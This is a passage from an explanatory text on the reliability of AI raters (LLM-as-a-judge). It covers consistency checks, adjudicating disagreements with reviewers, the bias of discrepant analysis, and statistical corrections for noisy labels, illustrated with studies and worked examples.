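The simplest check is to ask the same question again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of replies 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict, and for 28% of the pairs, more than 20% differed. If every pair had one right answer, the models were wrong in at least 13.6% of runs, since at best only the minority verdicts were wrong. But the study deliberately used closely matched replies, so many pairs may not have had a clear winner.

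Repetition also shows how many runs are needed for a stable verdict. In this study, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Voting removes noise but doesn't correct a mistake that the rater makes in most runs.

Rewording the prompt is a more demanding test. In a small experiment on ten of the questions, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes to the prompt, adding typos or line breaks or replacing five words with synonyms. They estimated the underlying quality of each item and measured how widely it varied among items with the same score. A rater passed if this spread varied by less than 10% between versions of the prompt.

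None of the seven models passed on every criterion. For GPT-4o-mini, the spread varied by 4% when it rated the relevance of summaries but by 92% when it rated whether they matched the source. More detailed instructions often helped. Choi and colleagues recommend comparing a rater with people only after it has passed the consistency tests. This order is sensible because disagreement with people is hard to interpret if a stray line break can change the scores.

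### Reversing the order and checking the ranking

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests both single pairs and whole rankings. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions, which gives 15 pairs per question, and had each rater compare every pair in both orders. They write *y*ᵢⱼ for the verdict when answer *i* comes first. It is 1 if the rater prefers *i*, −1 if it prefers *j* and 0 for a tie. A consistent rater's verdict changes sign when the order changes, so *y*ᵢⱼ = −*y*ⱼᵢ. The study uses two measures:

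- Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs for which *y*ᵢⱼ ≠ −*y*ⱼᵢ.
- Weak Total Order Violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

TOV extends the error bound to rankings. If the answers have a correct ranking, correcting every wrong verdict would make the verdicts consistent, so the rater made at least as many errors as its TOV.

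On the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. On the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows four of the 13 models, along with 20 graduate students who compared answers to 50 of the questions.

| Rater | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
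| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model, was unstable on a quarter of the hard pairs. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a similar failure rate, but the results list 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.) Gemini's TOV of 4.08 means that at least 14% of its verdicts on the hard set were wrong, if each question has a correct ranking. Six answers from the same model may not have one.

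TOV adds less to IPI than it seems to. Each unstable pair requires at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, this minimum is 3.75, leaving only 0.33 for contradictions between different pairs. Almost all of the models' inconsistency came from the order of the answers.

The human figures aren't directly comparable with the models'. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human IPI includes ordinary disagreement between two people. It doesn't measure how often one person would reverse their own verdict.

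The study also found that less consistent models, those with a higher TOV, tended to make more errors on 599 questions with reference labels (rank correlation 0.88). *Who can we trust?* (2026) similarly found that AI raters with fewer contradictory rankings tended to perform better. A team without labels could therefore use consistency to screen out weak raters. But the 13 models ranged from small, older ones to some of the best of 2025, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation might be much lower among raters of similar ability.

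### Contradictions that an average hides

A rater can also be inconsistent without reversing itself on any pair. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looked for cycles when four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 groups of three summaries per document. When the models judged coherence, an average of 0.8–4.1% of these groups formed a cycle, depending on the model. Yet 33–67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the model and criterion.

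The second range is high largely because each document has 56 groups, any of which can contain a cycle. At a rate of 0.8%, that gives about one cycle for every two documents, so it is unsurprising that a third of documents had one. The worst documents are more informative. For one of them, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 groups, or 30.4%, when random choices would produce 25% on average. The model's verdicts on that document were useless, which its average rate of 4.1% doesn't show.

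Gupta and Kumar suggest sending such documents to people. They also tried removing every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings didn't reliably match human rankings more closely. Removing a cycle requires changing one of its verdicts, and the cycle doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

A rater might score reply A at 7 and reply B at 6, but prefer B when comparing them directly. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its comparisons on only 32.5% of the hard pairs. The figure was 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, even though it was the least stable model when the order of the replies changed. A team that relied on a single consistency test could therefore pick a rater that does badly on another.

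Some of these conflicts come from rounding. If two replies deserve 6.6 and 7.4 but the scale allows only whole numbers, a rater that gives both a 7 and prefers the second has made no mistake. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts such cases as conflicts and tries to remove them by keeping more of the information in the model's output. The model scores each reply out of 100, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For comparisons, the method adds up the probabilities of each verdict across both orders of the replies and picks the verdict with the highest total.

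With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Contradictions among comparisons fell even more. The table shows the share of groups of four replies that contained at least one contradiction, and the share of comparisons that matched reference labels checked by people.

| AI rater | Contradictory groups, before | After | Correct comparisons, before | After |
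|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but much less than consistency did, and part of the rise may come from how Wang and colleagues counted ties. The standard method recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed between the two orders, and a tie counted as wrong if the reference label was not a tie. Breaking those ties at random would have got about half of them right, raising measured accuracy without improving judgment.

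The results for single scores don't have this problem, but they are less impressive. Conflicts fell by 5–8 percentage points, but the new score was closer than the old one to the reference score in only 45–57% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement.

### Raters that are consistently wrong

A rater that always prefers the longer reply can pass all of these tests. It gives the same verdict every time, whatever the order of the replies or the wording of the prompt. Its preferences never form a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. If it also scores replies by length, its scores match its comparisons.

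A rater must be consistent to be right every time, but the more consistent of two raters can still be the less accurate one. Suppose the longer reply is better in 60% of pairs. Rater K always chooses the longer reply, so it never contradicts itself and is right 60% of the time. Rater L reverses its choice on 20% of pairs when the two replies swap places, so on those pairs it is right in only one of the two orders. It is right in both orders on the rest, which makes it right 90% of the time overall.

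*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) found a milder version of this in two small models that users can run on their own computers. Each model scored 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the study compared the average with that of nine people.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
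| Average distance from people's average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over people's scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The model that more often gave the same rating when rerun agreed less with human raters. The two models' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either model's did with human ratings, which may reflect shared errors.

The study is limited because all the replies came from GPT-2, an old and very small model, and the raters were far weaker than the best current models. Few rating tasks produce agreement as close as the people's scores showed here, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two people. If that figure is typical of the task, noise in the human scores can't explain the models' low correlations. The study still shows that a high repeat rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

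The advice rater could have the same fault. If it overrates warm replies, it may give a 7 every time to the reply that urged an ultimatum, and neither repetition nor rewording would show that the right score was 3.

### When inconsistency is reasonable

Some contradictions don't involve a serious mistake. If two replies are almost equally good, choosing one today and the other tomorrow does little harm. Near-ties can also make a careful rater's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose three replies are worth 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8, and a rater calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. It will treat the first and second as equal, and the second and third as equal, but prefer the third to the first. Wang and colleagues count this as a violation, even though the rater has only ignored differences too small to matter. Most of the violations they found involved ties.

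One remedy is to measure the size of each contradiction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) does this for probabilities by calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a forecaster gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can profit whoever wins. A forecast that moves from 48% to 50% between runs is a much smaller contradiction. The paper counts a contradiction as a failure only if it is at least about as large as giving two such candidates a combined chance of 110%.

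Several criteria can also lead to cycles. Suppose a woman is thinking of moving out, and three possible replies to her would affect her calm, family ties and money as follows:

| Reply | Calm | Family ties | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
| 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

A rater that prefers whichever reply does better on two of the three criteria will prefer reply 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. It may have judged every criterion correctly, but nobody has decided how much each one matters. The cycle is still a problem for the advice rater because it has to give each reply a single score, and no three scores can fit a cycle. Its developers would need to set weights for the criteria or ask the woman what matters most to her, since running the rater more often would not be enough.

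Some of the measured inconsistency may occur because judges shift their criteria from one pair to the next. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, having a model write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Most of the inconsistency remained, so shifting criteria were at most part of the cause.

### Training raters to pass

Consistency is an attractive target for training raters because developers don't need to collect any labels. The final training stage of *FairJudge* (2026), for example, rewards judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings, whether or not they are right.

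A rater that checks something against several rules should reach the same result whether it considers the rules together or one at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), the researchers kept the original model's verdicts on single rules fixed and rewarded the rater when its verdict on the whole set matched them. Inconsistency fell significantly, though some remained. The paper notes that training in the other direction, from the whole set to the single rules, would be equally valid. The choice of direction matters because if the original model overlooks violations when it checks one rule at a time, training it to match those verdicts could teach it to overlook the same violations when it checks all the rules together.

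A rater could also become consistent by giving the same verdict to everything. The researchers checked for this and found that the trained model still used every possible verdict.

Paleka and colleagues tested more directly whether improving consistency improves accuracy. They used ten logical checks on forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Before they tried to improve consistency, forecasters with fewer violations were more accurate. For some checks the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, though others gave little information.

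They then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it was designed to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The models they used are now old, and a stronger model or a better method might do more. Even so, a correlation between consistency and accuracy among ordinary raters may not hold once developers optimise for consistency.

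Developers who train the advice rater on some checks should therefore reserve others for testing. Training the rater to ignore paraphrases might also teach it to ignore real changes, so they need to test whether it still responds to those (Section 6).

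## Settling disagreements with better-informed reviewers

If an AI rater gives a reply a 3 and a counsellor gives it an 8, the scores alone don't show which is closer to the truth. In adjudication, another reviewer decides. The reviewer's verdict is better evidence than one more ordinary rating only if the reviewer has information that the counsellor and the AI rater didn't have.

### What makes a reviewer better informed

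Expertise, time, access to sources and knowledge of later events can each correct different mistakes. A counsellor who skimmed the reply may only need time to reread it. One who believed a false claim about ending a lease needs to look up the law or ask a housing lawyer. If every counsellor wrongly expected the partner to respond well to an ultimatum, more reading won't reveal the mistake before he responds. Seniority alone adds little, because the head of a counselling service who reads the same reply for the same half-minute may notice nothing new.

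Reviewers can also inform each other. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*, had three retinal specialists grade eye photographs separately and then discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus. When the consensus differed from the original majority, it was most often because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A vote would have kept the mistake, but in discussion a specialist who had seen the bulges could point them out. A counsellor who persuades two colleagues about a marriage has no comparable evidence to show them, so their consensus may only reflect who argued best.

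Well-informed reviewers can still favour one side. A counsellor who knows that a colleague gave the 8 and a machine gave the 3 may defend the colleague, so developers should hide who gave which rating. Hiding the ratings too is safer, because a reviewer who sees a 3 and an 8 may settle on something in between. Several reviewers should decide separately before any discussion, so that developers can see how often they agree without influencing each other. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell" or "both are defensible". Without those options, the verdict on Grace and Hugo's dispute in Section 4 would reflect the reviewer's own values.

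Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items on which the AI rater and the human rater agreed. Skipping this step can make an AI rater look much better than it is.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

Suppose an AI rater and a person each label 1,000 replies as harmful or harmless, and a reviewer who is always right then settles every disagreement.

| AI rater | Person | Replies | How the AI rater scores after the review |
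|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 860 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Right |

The AI rater's true accuracy is 90%. It agrees with the person on 92% of the replies, including all 60 that both get wrong. After the review, it appears to be right on 96%. The reviewer made no mistakes, but she never saw those 60 replies, so the AI's answers on them still count as correct. In general, the corrected figure exceeds the true accuracy by the share of items on which the AI and the person give the same wrong answer.

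Tossing a coin for each of the 80 disagreements, instead of asking the expert, would also have produced a final figure of about 96%, because about 40 of them would have been settled in the AI rater's favour. The score can't fall, because settling a disagreement either turns it into an agreement or leaves it as it was.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of them. A definitive method then settles the other nine cases, eight in favour of the new test and one in favour of the old. Correcting the old test's results raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and makes the new test seem to miss only one of 46 sick patients. It actually misses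 seven of 51, but nobody rechecked six of those because the old test had missed them too.

The practice continues. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a study of a test for brain infections, investigated 62 discrepant results, could not resolve 34 of them, and then reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handled its disputed specimens more carefully. An independent laboratory retested them without knowing the original results, and the paper reported the retest results separately, leaving the main agreement figures unchanged.

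Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that correcting the disagreements always raises the figures but sometimes brings them closer to the truth. Suppose that, in the example above, the person alone is wrong on 90 replies instead of 40, and both are wrong on only 10. The AI rater is then right on 95% of replies. It agrees with the person on 87%, and the review raises this to 96%, which is nearly correct. But developers can't know which situation they are in until somebody checks some of the agreements.

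The reviewer needs to check only a sample of the agreements. In the original example, a reviewer who examined 200 of the 920 agreements at random would expect to find about 13 shared errors, or 6.5%. At that rate, the 920 agreements contain about 60 shared errors, which brings the AI rater's estimated accuracy back to 90%, with a margin of error of about three points. Reviewing 280 replies chosen at random from the whole set would be about as precise, but that sample would contain only about 22 disagreements, too few to show reliably whether the AI rater or the person is right more often.

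The savings can be larger when a team wants to know how many true cases a test catches. In a hypothetical example with 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 800 reviews, split equally among the two kinds of agreement and two kinds of disagreement, are as informative as about 1,450 reviews of randomly chosen specimens. Their calculation assumes a reviewer who is always right, and they say it is less clear how to use the results without one.

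### Reviewing the labels of three benchmarks

Reviewers have also found many errors in the labels of widely used test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten of these sets, had crowd workers check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of a set's labels were wrong. The figure is a minimum because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

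Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) show in *JEV-as-a-Judge* how such errors can affect a comparison between AI raters. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper rater that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. Their review covered 990 items from RewardBench (which appeared in Section 6), JudgeBench and HaluEval. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, many about reasoning, mathematics or code. In HaluEval, the rater judges whether an answer is faithful to the evidence supplied with it.

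A member of the research team reviewed all 163 items on which at least one of the two raters disagreed with the benchmark's label, plus 20 controls on which both agreed with it. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the raters' verdicts, and the researchers shuffled the order of the answers in each pair. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but not AI assistants. For pairs of answers, the reviewer could also choose "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine".

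The table covers the items on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with each other. A negative gap means that JEV was less accurate.

| Benchmark | Items | Decided for JEV | Decided for GPT-6 | Undecided | Gap by original labels | Gap by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 5 | 17 | 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 1 | 57 | 11 | −14.6 points | −16.0 points |
| HaluEval | 240 | 2 | 8 | 0 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |

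On HaluEval, the review reversed the ranking of the two raters and showed that the original labels had understated the accuracy of both. By those labels, JEV was right on six of the ten items where the raters disagreed, but the review overturned four of those six labels. It also overturned the labels of 24 of the 26 items that both raters had been marked wrong on. After these corrections, JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

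The gaps in the last column are more trustworthy than the corrected accuracies. When two raters give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the gap between them. The corrected accuracies, however, assume that every unreviewed label is right. The controls give this assumption some support, since the review confirmed 18 of the 20 labels and left the other two undecided. But 20 is a small sample. In the example of 1,000 replies, a random check of 20 agreements would find none of the shared errors about a quarter of the time.

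The undecided items needn't prevent a conclusion. For unclear test results, the FDA guidance suggests calculating the figures twice, counting all the unclear results first one way and then the other. Doing this with the undecided disputes on JudgeBench gives GPT-6 a lead of between 12.9 and 19.1 points, so it is clearly the better rater there. On RewardBench, the lead is between 1.25 and 4.75 points, before allowing for chance.

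Li and colleagues had planned for a second person to review every item, but they used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. A co-author decided the 39 items on which the model and the human reviewer disagreed. Nobody rechecked the 144 on which they agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained, as in discrepant analysis. The two agreed on 83.5% of the reviewed JudgeBench items but only 58% of those from RewardBench, where the questions are more often a matter of preference. The small gap on RewardBench is therefore much less certain than the large one on JudgeBench.

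### Whether a stronger model counts as better informed

Expert reviewers are expensive, so a team may use a stronger model to settle disagreements between AI raters and human experts. Grayzel (2026) tried this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using attempted solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. The result differed from the human experts' decision on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then graded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the AI raters on 18 and with the humans on 22.

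GPT-5.5's verdicts did not clearly favour either side, because with so few proofs the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The sample also overrepresented proofs that the AI raters had passed and the humans had failed. Weighting the two kinds of dispute by how often they occurred raises the share of verdicts in the AI raters' favour from 45% to about 48%.

Even a one-sided result would have been hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 had only the same information as the other models, namely the problem, reference solution, proof and instructions. The benchmark also has a marking scheme for each problem, but Grayzel didn't give it to the three raters or to GPT-5.5. A stronger model may notice a gap in an argument that weaker ones overlook, but it may also share their errors (Section 7).

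GPT-5.5 also had to use the same restricted scale. The instructions allowed the models to award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with a pass mark of 6, while the human experts used the full 0 to 7 scale. Of the 45 proofs that the AI raters passed and the humans failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A model that thought such a proof was mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans that one of these proofs should fail, it gave 0 or 1, which was on average 2.9 points away from the human grade.

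According to Grayzel, GPT-5.5's verdicts typically depended on a single technical decision, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That question is about the competition's rules, so an official who knows how markers have treated such citations is better informed about it than any model without that information, however good the model is at mathematics.

A stronger model is more useful when the right answer follows from what is on the page. In the review by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right in all 43 of its disputes with JEV about reasoning, coding or mathematics that the reviewers could decide. A team could reasonably use a strong model as a reviewer for such material once people have confirmed its verdicts on a sample of disputes. The case for using one is much weaker when the answer depends on something outside the text. For example, no model can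 work out from a woman's message why her sister has stopped answering her.

### Whether reviewers should see the AI rater's explanation

Most AI raters can explain their scores, which can save a reviewer time. If the explanation is that a reply gives the wrong notice period for a lease, she knows what to look up. But she may accept a fluent explanation that contains nothing she can check. The person who disagreed with the AI rater may have only clicked a thumbs-down button, without giving reasons.

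The FDA guidance warns against comparing a new test with any procedure that uses the new test's own result, because the comparison will tend to favour the test. Letting a reviewer read the AI rater's reasoning before she decides creates such a procedure. In the studies above, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the raters' verdicts from their human reviewer, and Grayzel avoided it by hiding the earlier grades from GPT-5.5. Their results therefore can't show how much explanations would have swayed the reviewers.

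Developers can measure how the AI rater's explanations affect their own reviewers by showing the explanations for a random half of the disputes. Suppose reviewers side with the AI rater in 50% of disputes without an explanation and 65% with one. The explanations might be informing the reviewers or merely persuading them. Developers can find out which by including disputes with known answers, such as disputes over replies in which they have inserted a false statement about tenancy law. If the explanations are informative, reviewers who see them should side with the AI rater more often when it is right, but not when it is wrong. A tougher test is to have the model write an equally confident explanation for the opposite verdict and show it to some of the reviewers. If reviewers tend to accept whichever explanation they receive, their verdicts are poor evidence about the rating.

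Reviewers can still benefit from explanations if they record a verdict first. They can then read the case for each rating, decide again and note what changed their minds. If a reviewer changed her verdict because she looked up the notice period, others can check that reason. If she says only that the explanation was "convincing", they have nothing to check, and her first verdict is probably the better evidence.

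### When nobody knows the answer yet

For the advice rater, reviewers can establish whether a reply misstated the law, misread the woman's message or left out a warning about a violent partner, but not whether an ultimatum will leave her better off in a year. If a panel of counsellors gives a verdict on that anyway, the developers should report it as an expert forecast.

A candid panel would leave many of these disputes undecided. Suppose reviewers examine 100 disputes between the advice rater and a counsellor. They side with the advice rater in 24 and the counsellor in 6, and can't decide the other 70. The developers could announce that the advice rater won 80% of the decided disputes, but those would mostly be about facts and so provide little evidence about the rater's forecasts. Counting the undecided disputes first against the advice rater and then in its favour gives a range from 24%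 to 94%, which is too wide to support any claim about how often it was right.

Reviewers who see only disagreements between the advice rater and the human panel might never see the reply from Section 1 that urged an ultimatum, because a rater that overrates warmth as the panel does would agree with the panel. A random sample of agreements could include the reply, but a reviewer who read only the woman's account would probably overrate it too (Section 7). Developers could instead recruit couples in which both people agree to describe the conflict, and have reviewers read both accounts before judging the replies. This would reveal some errors that everyone else had missed, although couples who volunteer may get on better than most.

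Waiting a year gives the reviewer more information, but it can also distort her judgment. If she knows that the couple separated, the ultimatum may seem obviously foolish to her, even if it was a sensible risk at the time or the couple would have separated anyway. She should therefore record one verdict before she learns what happened and another afterwards. If she changes her mind because the partner turned out to have lost his job, she has learned something about the advice, but if her only reason is that the relationship ended, she may have learned only the outcome.

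## Estimating accuracy when the reference labels contain errors

A company often needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are harmful. If it knows how often its AI rater flags harmless replies and how often it misses harmful ones, it can correct that figure without finding out which ratings are wrong.

### Correcting a rate

Suppose an AI rater flags 30% of a chatbot's replies as harmful. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags (called recall in Section 2), is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged, is 0.8. If *θ* is the true share of harmful replies, the flagged share *p* combines correct flags and false alarms:

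*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *θ* is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Among 700 replies, 100 would be harmful. The rater would flag 90 of those and 120 of the 600 harmless ones, which makes 210 flags, or 30% of the replies.

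The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that flags at random. Because the formula divides by *J*, any error in the other figures has a larger effect on the result when the rater is weak.

Sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the AI rater have labelled. Suppose the people recognise all 600 harmless replies but miss 40 of the 100 harmful ones because the tone is warm, and the rater misses ten harmful replies. The table compares the results when the rater's misses are unrelated to the people's and when all ten are among the 40 that the people missed.

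| Calibrating labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14.3% |
| People miss 40, unrelated to the rater's misses | 0.90 | 0.76 | 8.6% |
| People miss 40, including the rater's ten | 1.00 | 0.77 | 8.6% |

In the last row, the AI rater seems to catch every harmful reply, but the corrected rate is still far too low. If the calibration set is representative, the formula always gives the share of replies that these human raters would have called harmful, which is 60 in 700. It removes the AI rater's errors relative to the human raters but keeps all of the human raters' own errors.

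### When an AI rater saves human labels

Anyone who has 200 human labels for calibration could also just count how many of those replies are harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, worked out when the corrected AI rating is more precise than that simple count. Even with unlimited AI ratings, the corrected figure is uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If both equal *q*, the AI rater helps only when:

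*θ*(1 − *θ*) > *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)²

A rater with *q* = 0.9 therefore helps if between 17% and 83% of replies are harmful, but one with *q* = 0.85 does not help at any percentage.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI raters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and treated those votes as the truth. None of the raters was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction reduced bias in the Chatbot Arena win rates of all six chatbots they studied, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18–27 percentage points wide.

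Choosing between the count and the corrected rate wastes information, because the same labels can serve both purposes. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

1. The AI rater labels a large set of replies, and the company calculates the share it flags.
2. People label a small random sample of the same kind of reply, and the AI rater labels that sample too.
3. The company subtracts the AI rater's flagged share in the sample from the people's.
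4. It adds this difference to the flagged share in the large set.

If the AI rater flags 30% of 10,000 replies, and in a sample of 200 it flags 31% where people flag 14%, its rate in the sample is 17 points too high by the human standard. Subtracting 17 from 30 gives an estimate that people would flag 13% of all the replies. A refinement gives the AI ratings less weight when they are only weakly related to the human labels. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

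The table gives the margins of error for the rater above, with 200 randomly chosen human labels, all correct, and a very large number of AI ratings.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.1 |

The best method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the AI rater's labels and the correct ones. For example, if *ρ* is about 0.53, 200 labels can give an estimate as precise as about 280 would give alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no ratings of randomly chosen items, unless it models how the ratings depend on the items' content.

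They then proved a stricter limit. When the AI rater's accuracy is no higher than the success rate of the model it judges, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so the AI rater can at most double the effective number of human labels. The example meets this condition, since the chatbot gives a harmless reply 86% of the time and the rater is right 81% of the time. When failures are about as rare as the rater's mistakes, estimating the rater's error rate takes about as many labels as estimating the chatbot's failure rate.

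In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no ratings, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. The proof also allows a larger multiplier when judging is much easier than doing the task. A rater that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could make each label worth up to four.

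Leaving the ratings uncorrected can rank a worse model above a better one. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and rates models that also get all of those questions right. A model that gets 90% of the questions right would agree with this judge 90% of the time, while a perfect model would agree only 80% of the time and rank lower.

### Certifying that failures are rare

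Sometimes the company only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) converts the limit into the share of answers that the AI rater would flag at that failure rate. For a limit of 20% and the rater above, this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. The method then lowers this cut-off to allow for uncertainty about the rater, and certifies the chatbot only if the flagged share is below the lowered cut-off.

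With 200 calibrating labels and 10,000 AI ratings, the cut-off falls to about 29.5%, so a chatbot with 30% of its replies flagged fails narrowly. If the company knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the cut-off would be about 33.2% and the chatbot would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these figures the "oracle gap". The 200 human labels alone would be enough to certify the chatbot if 14% of them were "harmful", since the cut-off for a direct count is about 15%.

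The test is designed to limit the chance of certifying an unsafe model, for example to 5%. The paper describes this as a guarantee for finite samples, but its theorem adds an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test did considerably better than human labels alone when the AI rater was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but Feng and colleagues' method has the advantage of showing which kind of error makes a rater unsuitable. They warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

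### Reusing a correction for another model

If an AI rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a company using Rogan–Gladen can estimate them once and apply them to a chatbot with a very different share of harmful replies. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate remains unbiased, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the calibration set's failure rate differs from the chatbot's.

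But an AI rater's error rates may differ between chatbots. Suppose 20% of the replies from each of two chatbots are harmful. The rater's specificity is 0.8 for the first chatbot but 0.7 for the second, because it mistakes the second's blunt style for harm. It flags 34% of the first chatbot's replies and 42% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first chatbot's calibration gives 20% and 31%. The correction widens the false gap from 8 points to 11 because the formula divides it by *J*.

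Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences with exam questions whose answers were known. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths questions the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. In one comparison, reusing a calibration produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking *J* separately for each model before sharing a calibration. This requires human labels for each model, which reduces the saving from sharing.

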